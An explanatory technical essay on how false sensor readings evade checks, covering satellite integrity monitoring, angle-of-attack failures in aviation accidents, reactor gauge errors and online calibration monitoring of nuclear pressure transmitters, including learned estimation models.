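Passing this test does not guarantee an accurate position, because when the satellites are close together in the sky, a small error in distance can produce a large error in position. The receiver also checks whether the satellites' arrangement can keep the position error within a limit. Garmin's *What Is RAIM and How Does It Affect Approach Operations?* gives limits of 2.0 nautical miles en route, 1.0 near an airport and 0.3 on approaches without vertical guidance.

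Removing a suspect satellite can let the aircraft continue its approach, but it also raises the integrity risk, as Joerger and Pervan show in *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi-Squared ARAIM*. The receiver may exclude a healthy satellite and keep the faulty one, which leaves the crew with a misleading position and no warning.

Faults in several satellites can also produce errors that all fit the same false position, which shifts the aircraft's calculated position while leaving the residuals small. An equal error in every distance does no harm, because the receiver treats it as a clock error. *New Advanced RAIM Improved Availability* explains that conventional RAIM cannot detect simultaneous faults reliably enough for demanding approaches with vertical guidance. Blanch, Walter and colleagues (2012) describe a successor in *Advanced RAIM User Algorithm Description*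 that accounts for the probability of faults in more than one satellite.

### Synthetic angle of attack on the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack vanes, so it cannot choose the middle of three physical readings. The patent *Dual channel signal selection and fault detection system* describes an older way to make up for a missing third reading, in which a middle-value selector receives two measured signals and a calculated one. The calculated signal depends partly on the selector's own output, so it is less independent than a third instrument would be.

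Boeing chose a different method after the accidents of 2018 and 2019. Aviation Week's *Boeing Jump-Starts 737 MAX Angle-Of-Attack System Retrofits* describes the new system, which EASA required, as a third source of data, although it consists of five software monitors on the two existing vanes. The monitors check that the vanes behave as expected in each phase of flight. For example, the vanes should swing briefly to a high angle as the aircraft lifts off, then return to near zero as it gains speed. A bird strike may make a vane jump to a very high angle and lose its anti-icing current. When a vane fails a check, the software blocks its data or substitutes a default value, and identifies the failed vane to the pilots.

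Because the monitors test each vane against expected behaviour, they could catch a failure that affects both vanes the same way, which comparing the two vanes would miss. Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records for vane failures and concluded that the monitors would have caught every one. Boeing does not give the number of failures or say how often the monitors would have rejected a healthy vane. If there were 30 failures, catching all of them would still be consistent with missing up to about 10 percent of future failures.

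US law now requires this kind of system on new 737 MAX aircraft from October 2027 and on existing ones by October 2029. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) ties these deadlines to certification of the 737-10, the largest version. The FAA certified it on 20 October 2026 (Ryan, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, 2026).

### Learned virtual sensors

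A virtual sensor is a program that estimates a quantity from other measurements. Engineers can write the physical equations by hand, as in the angle-of-attack formula, or train a model to learn the relationship. The 2025 review *From Physics to Machine Learning and Back* describes using virtual sensors to replace a failed sensor and to check a working one through its residuals, the differences between its readings and the estimates.

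In *Estimating Flow Velocity and Vehicle Angle-of-Attack from Non-invasive Piezoelectric Structural Measurements*, Smith, Swift and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to estimate speed and angle of attack from vibrations in a vehicle's skin. Their sensors sit inside the skin, so ice cannot block them as it can block an airspeed probe. The data came from 16 wind-tunnel runs. On test data, the mean error was 0.44 degrees in angle and less than 2.27 metres per second in speed. The percentages they report imply a speed of roughly 1,080 metres per second, far faster than an airliner flies.

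An estimate that accurate would easily expose a vane that read 17 degrees too high, though not one off by half a degree. The test was lenient, however, because the researchers took their test data from the middle of each run instead of holding out whole runs.

Other methods do not need recordings of real faults. In *Reconstruction-Based Diagnosis through Gödel-Regularized Virtual Observability*, Niggemann, Ehrhardt and Diedrich (2026) train a network only on normal data. It predicts normal behaviour and reconstructs quantities that have no sensor. To find the likely cause of a fault, it compares when each deviation began. They tested it on synthetic networks, a standard simulated chemical plant and data from two modular production plants. *Data-Driven Sensor Fault Diagnosis with Proven Guarantees* (2025) adds artificial faults to sensor data and trains detectors to find them, using a model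 of a vehicle's suspension as its example. Both approaches still need representative data, because an unfamiliar but healthy condition can look like a fault, and a real fault may not resemble an artificial one.

A learned check can also depend on the sensor it is checking. If the model's inputs include the vane's reading, a bad reading can shift the estimate towards the bad value. This matters for designs such as the one in *Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data* (2025), where a single network monitors an array of reactor sensors. Using one network is practical because a modern reactor system can have up to 2,000 signals to monitor, but it means one bad input can affect many estimates. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026) introduces a benchmark for how well virtual sensors perform when other sensors fail.

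A model can also depend on a vane through its training data, even if the vane is not an input. A model trained on readings from a vane with a constant 2-degree error will reproduce that error, so the difference between the model's estimate and the vane's reading will stay near zero. Smith and colleagues used vibration sensors, which are physically different from a vane, but their network was still trained on reference values that other instruments had to measure correctly.

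Undetected errors can become much more common when a check depends on the sensor it is checking. If a sensor gives a wrong reading once in 1,000 flights and an independent check misses 1 percent of wrong readings, one flight in 100,000 has an undetected error. If 10 percent of the sensor's faults also corrupt the check, the rate rises to about 11 in 100,000. Engineers can measure part of this dependence by adding 5 degrees to the vane's reading in recorded data and running the model again. If the estimate rises by 4 degrees, the residual changes by only 1 degree, too little to cross the threshold in the earlier example.

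## Accidents in which a wrong reading was believed

In the six cases below, investigators found that a false value passed the existing checks and a computer or a crew acted on it. The causes were a single faulty source, a problem common to several sensors, a transient, an indirect measurement, conditions beyond the instrument's design, and a computer that mishandled a correct reading. None of the systems used machine learning.

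### A single source: the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed into the Java Sea minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. Mechanics had replaced the left angle-of-attack vane the day before, and nobody noticed that the new one was off by 21 degrees, as Keneally (2019) reports in *Indonesian aviation authority releases report on the Lion Air crash*.

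The vane sent its readings to the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down when the angle of attack became too high. MCAS used only one vane at a time, although the aircraft had a working one on the other side of its nose. The pilots repeatedly brought the nose back up, and each time MCAS pushed it down again. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), Indonesia's investigators found that MCAS relied too heavily on one sensor and that the replacement vane was not properly calibrated.

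American rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe. The design passed certification because Boeing counted on the crew to handle a malfunction. *Case Study Lion Air 610* (Albright, 2019) explains that the company assumed pilots would recognise an MCAS malfunction and treat it like a fault they already knew. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. An alert should have appeared when the two vanes disagreed by more than 10 degrees for 10 seconds, but it did not work on this aircraft because Boeing's software had mistakenly linked it to an optional display that Lion Air had not bought.

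On 10 March 2019, MCAS again acted on a false reading from one vane, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX. Boeing then redesigned MCAS to use both vanes (AirlineRatings, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*). In the version the FAA approved in November 2020, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight if the vanes differ by more than 5.5 degrees.

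Two vanes are enough for this purpose because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS, so the computer doesn't have to work out which vane is wrong. A function that must keep working after a fault needs further evidence, such as the output of the software monitors Boeing later developed for the vanes.

### A shared cause: XL Airways Germany 888T

An Airbus A320 has three angle-of-attack vanes, so its computers can normally reject a faulty reading that disagrees with the other two. On 27 November 2008, XL Airways Germany flight 888T left Perpignan, France, to check an A320's systems before the airline returned it to its owner. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that vanes 1 and 2 stopped moving in level flight at about 32,000 feet. Maintenance technicians had earlier rinsed the aircraft without properly protecting the vanes. Water got in and froze at altitude, according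 to AIN's *A320 accident crew did not notice jammed AOA probes* (2010).

One rinse had disabled two of the three vanes, so voting could not protect the aircraft. If both were frozen at 4 degrees and the true angle was 15 degrees, for example, the middle reading would be 4, and software that rejects the outlier would reject the only correct vane.

The crew then slowed the aircraft to check that its automatic protection would prevent a stall. *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008* explains that the protection could not work with two vanes blocked. The pilots kept slowing down, and the aircraft stalled too low to recover. All seven people aboard died. Albright (2016) points out in *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* that the crew had neither formal training for such flights nor a specified test procedure.

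Comparing the vane readings with the aircraft's speed could have revealed that the vanes were frozen. In level flight with the flaps unchanged, the wing's lift coefficient must quadruple when the speed halves, so the angle of attack has to rise considerably. A vane that does not move during such a slowdown must be wrong, even if another vane gives the same reading.

European rules introduced in 2019 cover crew qualifications and procedures for maintenance check flights. They address the improvisation that the BEA criticised but don't remove the weakness in voting. In November 2014, two frozen vanes on a Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao, Spain, triggered the protection when it should not have activated, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet. EASA responded with an emergency directive that gave crews a procedure for switching off the false data.

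### A transient: Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data inertial reference units began sending spikes of wrong data. These units supply the flight computers with values such as airspeed, altitude and angle of attack. Two minutes later the computers pitched the aircraft down, injuring at least 110 of the 303 passengers, according to *In-flight upset* (2011) by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB). The ATSB had established in an interim report that the other two units were still working correctly.

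The faulty unit did not mark its data as invalid, so the computers had to detect the errors. They normally averaged the angles from units 1 and 2 and compared each with the median of all three readings. If one reading differed too much from the median, the computers used the last good average for 1.2 seconds. If the difference lasted more than a second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight.

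This worked for a lasting fault and for a single short spike, which was over before the hold ended. But if a second spike arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, the computers accepted it. Suppose the true angle is 2 degrees and the spike reads 50. The average becomes 26 degrees, so the computers respond as if the aircraft were about to stall. The middle-value method, which would have failed on flight 888T, would have removed this spike, because the middle of 50, 2 and 2 is 2.

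The ATSB's findings, quoted in flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*, describe this as the only known case in over 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft. One event in 28 million hours is about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, though a single event gives only a rough estimate. That rate would be tolerable for a failure graded hazardous but not for one graded catastrophic.

Airbus redesigned the algorithm. According to *Qantas Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA flight QF72*, the safety assessment in the early 1990s had not fully considered frequent data spikes. The report also mentions two other occurrences of the same fault in a reference unit. The ATSB could not establish what triggered the spikes, but the new algorithm reduces the danger even when the cause of the bad data is unknown.

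### An indirect measurement: Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened correctly when the pressure rose, but then failed to close, and coolant escaped from the reactor. *Report Of The President's Commission* (1979) found that the indicator light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators took this to mean that it had closed. Coolant continued to escape for more than two hours, and part of the core melted.

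The President's Commission also reported that the plant had installed the light because the same valve had stuck open a year earlier. The light could reveal a missing command but not a stuck valve, so it could not detect the fault that had prompted its installation. A second light wired to the same signal would have had the same limitation.

The operators also inferred the amount of water in the reactor from the water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling system. That level is a good guide when the rest of the system is full of water, but steam had begun to form. Water moved up towards the open valve at the top of the pressurizer, so the level there rose while the reactor lost coolant. The operators reduced the flow of emergency cooling water because they thought the system was too full.

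A high temperature in the pipe beyond the valve was independent evidence that hot coolant was escaping. The operators discounted it because the valve had a known leak that had already made the pipe hot before the accident.

The NRC later required control rooms to have a direct indication of the position of relief and safety valves. Its guidance allowed either a reliable position detector on the valve or a reliable indication of flow in the discharge pipe. The NRC also required instruments that could show when the core was not being cooled adequately, so that operators would not have to infer this from the pressurizer level.

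### Conditions beyond the design: Fukushima Daiichi

The water-level gauges at Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1 worked by comparing two columns of water. The reference column should keep a fixed height, while the other follows the level in the reactor. Tokyo Electric Power Company, the plant's owner, describes the principle in TEPCO's *Evaluation of plant status by the fuel range water level indicators*. In simplified form,

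indicated level = H₀ − (Hₛ − Hᵣ),

where H₀ is the reference column's intended height, Hₛ is its actual height and Hᵣ is the height of the reactor-side column. If both columns behave as designed, Hₛ equals H₀ and the gauge shows the level in the reactor. If 2 metres of water evaporate from the reference column, the reading is 2 metres too high.

After the tsunami of 11 March 2011 disabled the plant's power supplies, the reactor overheated and this assumption failed. At 00:30 the next day, the reading rose to 1.3 metres above the top of the fuel and stayed there until about 06:00. TEPCO later calculated that this roughly matched what the gauge would show if the reference column had partly evaporated, the reactor-side pipe was almost full, and the water in the reactor was below the point where the pipe joined it. With the water that low, the gauge could no longer measure the reactor's water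 level.

By about noon the reading had fallen to 1.7 metres below the top of the fuel, where it remained. This was the reading the gauge would give if the reactor-side pipe had lost all its water. Evaporation in the gauge's own pipework could therefore account for the 3-metre fall, although it looked like a change in the reactor.

Workers tested the instrument in May 2011. They found no significant drift and made no correction because its errors were within the permitted range (TEPCO, 2011). The company still concluded from the measurements that the water was more than 5 metres below the top of the fuel. The transmitter converted pressure differences correctly, but those differences no longer represented the water level. The same evaporation could have affected another gauge of the same type.

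Japan's 2013 rules require plants to be able to estimate essential quantities when an accident makes them difficult to measure. In 2012, the US NRC ordered plants to install reliable water-level instruments in spent-fuel pools, because uncertainty about the pools at Fukushima had distracted those responding to the accident. The order did not cover the reactor gauges that had given the false readings.

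### Corruption in processing: the Airbus A320 in 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air pitched down and lost about 100 feet. Of the 124 people aboard, 22 had minor injuries. The preliminary account from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), describes a concern with the software design of the elevator aileron computer (ELAC) as a possible contributing factor. The ELAC controls the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft.

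Wise (2026) reports in *The Mysterious Case of the JetBlue Flight That Went Into Free Fall* that investigators found no defect in the sensors. According to Wise, a particle flipped one bit in the computer's memory, and the computer responded to a movement that was not happening. Flipping one bit can turn 46 into 62, for example.

Software can protect important values from such changes by keeping several copies. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026) describes how the Airbus A380's landing-gear software kept three copies, one with every bit reversed. It would store 46 as 00101110 twice and as 11010001 once. If one copy changed, the software could detect the mismatch and restore the value from the other two. Error-correcting memory also helps but does not protect values inside the processor.

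On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation" might corrupt data critical to flight controls, and asked airlines to take immediate action. EASA and the FAA made the action mandatory the same day. The problem affected the ELAC B computer when it ran software version L104. AeroMorning reports that it did not affect earlier versions or the ELAC E computer. Airlines had to return to version L103+ before the next flight, except for ferry flights without passengers. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, but by 1 December fewer than 100 still needed the change, according to Airbus.

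The cause is uncertain, despite the quick response. Researchers at the University of Surrey called Airbus's explanation puzzling because radiation levels were normal that day. A particle from outside the solar system could still have struck the computer, as in Wise's account, because such particles arrive all the time. Daniels suspects that the new software lacked adequate cross-checking but calls any explanation of the incident a guess.

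The timing is also unclear. According to Wise, the second ELAC took over within seconds and corrected the error. But preliminary information in BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* suggests that the aircraft probably pitched down during a switch between the two computers. If so, the switch may have been part of the problem.

The NTSB's investigation was still open in late August 2026. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July, describes an ELAC malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation. It keeps the ban on L104 for the affected aircraft but allows approved alternatives to L103+. The directive identifies the faulty units by part number, so airlines can find them through their maintenance records even though the cause is uncertain.

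### Which comparison would have exposed the error

Comparing identical sensors would have been enough to catch the false reading in only two of the six cases. In each of the other four, different evidence conflicted with the false value or could have been used to check it.

| Case | Comparing identical sensors | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Would have exposed the faulty vane | Airspeed and the aircraft's motion |
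| XL Airways 888T | Favoured the two frozen vanes | Falling speed in level flight |
| Qantas 72 | Would have exposed the spike | Steady flight before the pitch-down |
| Three Mile Island | No help if both used the command signal | Temperature beyond the valve |
| Fukushima Unit 1 | No help if both gauges lost water | Conditions around the gauge's pipes |
| JetBlue A320 | No help, because the sensors were healthy | A separate computer's calculation |

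Evidence that a reading is wrong helps only if a computer or a person uses it in time. The second vane on the Lion Air aircraft worked correctly throughout the flight, and the operators at Three Mile Island could read the pipe temperature.

### What carries over to a learned system

A neural network that received only Lion Air's left vane would have had no more information than MCAS did. Giving it both vanes might not solve the problem. Suppose a simple model estimates the angle of attack as

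estimate = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂,

where a₁ and a₂ are the two readings and w₁ and w₂ are learned weights. If all the training data come from healthy aircraft, the readings are almost equal, and any pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits about equally well. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, an error of 21 degrees in the left vane shifts the estimate by 10.5 degrees. With weights of 1 and 0, it shifts the estimate by the full 21. The model then depends on a single sensor even though it has two inputs, and a test on healthy aircraft will not reveal this.

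Engineers can find such a dependence by adding faults to recorded data, but they have to include the right ones. A fault seen once in 28 million flight hours will probably be absent from both the training set and the test set. Suppose a filter fails only when two spikes arrive between 1.15 and 1.25 seconds apart. If engineers choose intervals at random between 0 and 10 seconds, each trial has a 1 percent chance of triggering the failure, and about 460 trials give a 99 percent chance of triggering it at least once. The same method works for conventional software, but only if someone has thought to test pairs of spikes.

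The error at Three Mile Island can recur in training data. If a plant's archive has a column called "relief valve closed" that stores the command to close, a model will learn from false labels whenever the valve sticks open. This can happen even if the data is complete and has not been altered since it was recorded. The provenance record therefore has to state what physical event produced the signal, as well as what happened to the data afterwards.

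At Fukushima, a reading of 1.3 metres above the fuel might have been within a model's familiar input range, and a runtime monitor that checked only that range could have accepted it. To detect the error, the monitor would also have needed information about the conditions around the gauge, such as the containment temperature.

Bit flips can affect a model's weights as well as its inputs. Wise cites a study that found one flipped bit every 3.2 years in an average graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most large models. At that rate, a thousand processors would have one about every 28 hours. In the common 32-bit format, changing the lowest bit of a weight of 0.5 alters it by about 0.00000006, while changing the highest bit of its exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. A checksum can detect either change in stored weights, but not an error that arises during a calculation.

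These accidents cannot show whether a learned system would fail more or less often than the systems that did. Accident reports leave out the many flights and years of reactor operation in which the same checks worked, and no learned model faced the same faults. The accidents also show how repairing a conventional system differs from repairing a learned one. Boeing could add a rule that switches off MCAS when the vanes disagree, then test that rule directly. A neural network may contain no separate rule to correct, so its developers would have to retrain it and retest its other behaviour, or put a conventional check in front of it.

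## Watching sensor calibration while a reactor runs

Most of the false readings in those accidents appeared within minutes or hours, but drift is slower. A pressure transmitter's reading may take months to move 0.1 MPa from the true pressure, so reactor staff have time to find the error before anyone needs the reading.

Nuclear plants traditionally check the calibration of pressure transmitters by hand during refuelling outages, which come every 18 to 24 months. A technician isolates the transmitter from the reactor, applies several known pressures and records the output at each. If an output is outside its tolerance, the technician adjusts the transmitter's zero, which shifts every output equally, or its span, which sets how much the output rises for each unit of pressure.

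Most of these checks find nothing to correct. Analysis and Measurement Services (AMS), a Tennessee company that tests nuclear instruments, estimates that about 90 percent of pressure, level and flow transmitters stay in calibration for longer than a fuel cycle, according to the *Draft Safety Evaluation by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Checking can also introduce errors. AMS's *Response to Request for Additional Information* (2021) cites Sizewell B, a British reactor where this happened to about 5 percent of transmitters during an outage, and staff had to calibrate them again within a couple of months.

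Long gaps between checks are a further weakness. With checks 18 months apart, a transmitter that goes out of tolerance at a random moment stays that way for nine months on average, unless operators notice that its readings differ from those of neighbouring transmitters. Online monitoring makes this comparison systematically, using readings the plant computer already stores to identify which transmitters a technician needs to visit.

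### From stored readings to a work list

Engineers group the transmitters that measure the same quantity, retrieve their readings and remove spikes, gaps and stuck values. They then estimate the true value at each moment and subtract it from each reading to get the transmitter's deviation, a form of the residual described earlier. If a transmitter's average deviation exceeds a limit, they add it to the list for a hands-on check.

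The simplest estimate is the average of the group. Suppose four transmitters measure a true pressure of about 15.5 MPa and one of them, D, has drifted.

| Transmitter | Reading (MPa) | Deviation from the average of all four | Deviation from the average of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15.49 | −0.09 | −0.01 |
| B | 15.52 | −0.06 | +0.02 |
| C | 15.50 | −0.08 | 0.00 |
| D | 15.81 | +0.23 | +0.31 |

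D pulls the average up by a quarter of its error, so its error looks smaller than it is and the healthy transmitters appear to read low. With a limit of 0.11 MPa, comparing each reading with the simple average still singles out D. But if D had drifted by 0.5 MPa, the other three would each appear to read 0.125 MPa too low, and all four would exceed the limit. AMS therefore also uses parity space, a technique that checks whether the readings agree, so that the analyst can drop an outlier before averaging the rest.

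The monitoring limit has to be consistent with the plant's setpoint calculation. A setpoint is the reading at which a channel sends a shutdown signal, and engineers place it far enough from the safety limit to allow for instrument error. The same calculation sets the as-found tolerance, which is how far a healthy transmitter may drift between calibrations. The NRC wants the monitoring limit to be tighter than this tolerance, but not so tight that it flags transmitters working acceptably.

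AMS combines the uncertainties of every component from the transmitter to the stored data. If the uncertainties are independent, values of 0.10 MPa for the transmitter, 0.04 MPa for a signal converter and 0.03 MPa for the computer input would give a limit of √(0.10² + 0.04² + 0.03²), or about 0.11 MPa. A plant with an as-found tolerance of 0.15 MPa could use that limit. Any of these components could cause a large deviation, so the NRC tells plants to attribute it to the transmitter until tests show otherwise.

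Data from steady operation cover only one point in a transmitter's range, so AMS also analyses data from startup and shutdown. A transmitter whose span is 2 percent too large reads 0.04 MPa high at 2 MPa and 0.31 MPa high at 15.5 MPa, whereas a shifted zero would produce the same error at both pressures.

The analyst enters the results for startup, each month of operation and shutdown in one table. At Sizewell B, one of four level transmitters exceeded its limit in every period of a cycle that ran from May 2013 to October 2014, which made it easy to judge. When a transmitter exceeds its limit only once or twice, the analyst has to consider its location and what was happening at the plant. AMS recommends flagging doubtful cases, and stated in 2021 that no automated system could yet replace the human analyst.

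Some transmitters are unsuitable for online monitoring because normal operation never brings them near their setpoints. A containment pressure transmitter may spend years near the bottom of its range, and agreement there is weak evidence of how it would read in an accident. AMS (2021) told the NRC that online monitoring may not be usable for such transmitters. If a plant cannot justify leaving part of the range untested, the NRC requires it to continue periodic calibration.

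### Estimating the true value with a learned model

Averaging works only where several sensors measure the same quantity. A learned model can also use related measurements, such as steam flow, feedwater flow and turbine power, which rise and fall together. An auto-associative model takes in all the readings and estimates what each should be if the plant is behaving as it did in the training data.

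Kernel regression does this by comparing the current readings with stored records from healthy operation. The more closely a record matches, the more weight it gets:

wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ² / 2h²), where dᵢ² = Σ (xⱼ − mᵢⱼ)²

estimate = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here xⱼ is the current reading of signal j, mᵢⱼ is its value in stored record i, and mᵢ is the whole record. The bandwidth, h, sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

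Suppose engineers scale the three signals so that each reads 1 at low output, 2 at medium and 3 at high, and store one record for each state. The plant is at medium output, but the feedwater flow meter has drifted and reads 3. With h equal to 1, the model compares the readings (2, 2, 3) with its records as follows.

| Stored record | Squared distance, d² | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 6 | 0.05 |
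| (2, 2, 2) | 1 | 0.61 |
| (3, 3, 3) | 2 | 0.37 |

The weighted average is 2.31 for every signal, so the faulty meter appears to read 0.69 too high, when its true error is 1, and the two healthy instruments appear to read 0.31 too low. Engineers call this spillover. It happens because the bad reading affects which records the model uses for all its estimates.

Leaving the suspect reading out of the distance calculation removes the spillover here. The estimate returns to 2 and the meter's full error appears. But the software must be told which reading to leave out, or repeat the calculation without each signal in turn.

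Kernel regression also fails outside the conditions in its stored records. If the owner raises the plant's power and all three signals correctly read 4, the model estimates 2.99 because it can only average stored values. Three accurate instruments then appear to have drifted by the same amount. The training records therefore have to cover every state in which engineers will use the model. Aviation regulators face the same completeness problem with training data.

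The multivariate state estimation technique also compares readings with stored records, but it accounts for how similar the records are to one another:

estimate = D(Dᵀ ⊗ D)⁻¹(Dᵀ ⊗ x)

D holds the stored records as columns, x holds the current readings, and ⊗ calculates a similarity for each pair. If the current readings exactly match a stored record, the inverse matrix makes the estimate match it too. Kernel regression smooths instead, so in the example above it would estimate 1.19 for a healthy plant at low output, where the right answer is 1. Nearly identical records can make the inverse calculation unstable, so engineers have to select the records carefully.

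### Detecting a small shift that lasts

A fixed limit ignores evidence that builds up over time. One residual of 0.10 MPa means little if ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, but a run of such residuals is strong evidence of a fault. The sequential probability ratio test adds up this evidence. It compares two explanations: that the residuals average zero, or that they average some shift M. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, each new residual r adds

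(M / σ²) · (r − M/2)

to a running total. The software declares a fault when the total rises above ln[(1 − b)/a] and declares the sensor healthy when it falls below ln[b/(1 − a)]. Here a is the accepted probability of a false alarm and b is the accepted probability of missing a real shift.

With a at 0.001 and b at 0.01, the thresholds are 6.9 and −4.6. For a shift of 0.10 MPa and noise of 0.05 MPa, each residual r adds 40(r − 0.05) to the running total. A sensor that reads 0.10 MPa too high adds 2 per reading on average and crosses the upper threshold after about four readings. A test of a single reading at three standard deviations would usually pass this sensor. A healthy sensor subtracts 2 per reading on average and reaches the lower threshold after about three readings, and the test then restarts. A second test with the signs reversed checks for downward drift.

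The false-alarm probability applies to each decision. At one reading a minute and three readings per decision, the software makes about 480 decisions a day, so a probability of 0.001 could produce a false alarm every two days. Correlated noise causes more false alarms, because the formula assumes the readings are independent. Calibration decisions can wait for months, so engineers can space the readings further apart. AMS's method is simpler and compares average deviations with fixed limits.

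### Listening for slow sensors and blocked lines

Averages and learned estimates don't reliably detect a transmitter that is accurate but slow. A partly blocked sensing line has this effect, and the channel may then respond too late in an accident. The NRC evaluation covers 35 ways transmitters fail, and drift monitoring can detect 31 of them. The other four slow the response. Three are thickening of the fluid inside the transmitter, counted separately for each of the three transmitter designs in the analysis, and the fourth is a blockage in a ceramic part.

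Noise analysis can detect a pressure transmitter that has become slow to respond. Pressure in a running reactor fluctuates constantly, and a slow transmitter follows the fast fluctuations less closely than a healthy one. Engineers typically record the signal for an hour at a high rate, such as 2,000 samples a second, and calculate how much of the fluctuation lies at each frequency. Plant computers usually sample too slowly for this, so engineers need separate recording equipment.

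For a simple lag with time constant τ, the fraction of a fluctuation at frequency f that reaches the output is

1 / √[1 + (2πfτ)²].

AMS gives examples from the Farley plant in Alabama and from Sizewell B, where blocked sensing lines took more than 10 seconds to respond, compared with less than 0.5 seconds after staff cleared them. If those figures were time constants, the clear line would pass 30 percent of a fluctuation at one cycle per second, and the blocked line would pass 1.6 percent.

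The method needs pressure fluctuations. Where the natural ones are too small, AMS can inject artificial ones, and it told the NRC that it had tested hundreds of transmitters this way.

Noise analysis became part of the case for online monitoring because many plants had been allowed to stop testing sensor response times, on the grounds that routine calibration would reveal a seriously slow sensor. Ending routine calibration would remove that justification, so the NRC requires each plant to re-examine it before adopting online monitoring.

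### Approval in 2000, and two decades without use

The American effort began with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies. It prepared a topical report, TR-104965. A topical report lets the NRC review a method once so that individual plants can cite it later. According to EPRI's *On-Line Monitoring* (2002), a working group of utilities developed the report, with presentations to NRC staff during the work, and the NRC issued its safety evaluation in July 2000.

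The approval came with fourteen stipulations. Plants had to calibrate at least one sensor in each redundant group every fuel cycle, plus any the monitoring flagged, and every sensor at least once every eight years. They also had to address the loss of traceability to measurement standards, because comparing transmitters with one another does not check any of them against a reference of known accuracy.

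Shumaker, of AMS, writes that the industry did not use the approval because it found a few of the fourteen stipulations too restrictive and too expensive. One plant applied in 2006 with a response to all fourteen, but withdrew its application that year after receiving further questions from the NRC, according to AMS (2021). The NRC published NUREG/CR-6895, a three-volume technical review that compared the research literature with the requirements of 2000. Sizewell B used online monitoring for years while continuing manual calibrations, which allowed engineers to compare the two.

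EPRI had proposed to verify calibration by online monitoring. AMS submitted a topical report in July 2020 that proposed using online monitoring only to identify transmitters that need a calibration check, which technicians would then carry out with equipment traceable to national standards. The proposals differ less in practice than this suggests, because a transmitter that the software does not flag still goes without a check.

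### What the NRC accepted in 2021

The NRC completed its safety evaluation on 11 August 2021. In September, *-A Verification of AMS Topical Report AMS-TR-0720R2* (Holonich, 2021) confirmed that the final report was acceptable within the limits set out in that evaluation. The table shows the main ones.

| Subject | Within the approved method | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruments | Pressure, level and flow transmitters | Other sensors, such as thermometers |
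| Estimation | Simple averaging and parity space | Kernel regression, neural networks and physical models |
| Equipment | The transmitter | The rest of the channel, which keeps its existing schedule |
| Interval | Until the transmitter is flagged or a maximum interval expires | Indefinite operation without calibration |

During the review, NRC staff asked why AMS had not mentioned algorithms such as neural networks, kernel regression and multivariate state estimation. AMS replied that it wanted approval for the two averaging techniques, and that a plant would have to seek approval for any other. Averaging is easier to review because it has no training data, so reviewers don't have to judge that data's coverage.

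The most direct evidence came from Sizewell B, because staff there calibrated transmitters by hand while the monitoring was running. The two methods gave the same result in 81.8 percent of calibrations. In 17.7 percent, monitoring flagged a transmitter that the technician found acceptable. In the remaining 0.5 percent, the technician found a fault that monitoring had missed.

The 0.5 percent is a share of all calibrations, and most transmitters were healthy, so the chance of missing a transmitter that has drifted must be higher. If 10 percent of transmitters needed adjustment, in line with AMS's general estimate, monitoring missed one in 20 of those. About two-thirds of the transmitters it flagged would then have been healthy, but technicians would have had to visit only 27 percent of all transmitters.

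A later count from Sizewell B is less favourable. Of 921 transmitters monitored between 2005 and 2020, 11 passed monitoring but then failed manual calibration. AMS compares this rate of about 1 percent with the 5 percent of transmitters that staff miscalibrate during outages. The comparison is fair for how many transmitters each practice leaves out of calibration, but it doesn't show how many drifted transmitters monitoring misses. If 10 percent of the 921 had drifted, monitoring missed about one in eight of them.

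AMS gives 11 such misses for the whole period, but an EPRI report it quotes gives 12 for the first three of those cycles alone. EPRI and the plant's staff explained 11 of the 12. All 12 transmitters read too high, which would happen by chance only about once in 4,000 times if each direction were equally likely. EPRI suggested that the test equipment used for manual calibration was slightly off. That is plausible, but a shared drift in the transmitters would also push the errors in one direction.

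### When every sensor drifts together

If four transmitters all drift upwards by 0.2 MPa, their average rises by the same amount and every deviation from it stays at zero. If only three drift, the result is worse, because the correct transmitter is the one that exceeds the limit. It deviates from the simple average by −0.15 MPa, while the other three deviate by only +0.05 MPa each. Voting failed in the same way on XL Airways flight 888T.

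NRC staff raised this objection during their audit. They knew of a US plant where three of four sensors had drifted together, and of six pressure switches that all shifted in the same direction because of their design. AMS replied that the switches were a different kind of device, and that large studies of nuclear-grade transmitters had found no shared drift. Its preliminary written answer did not discuss the three sensors.

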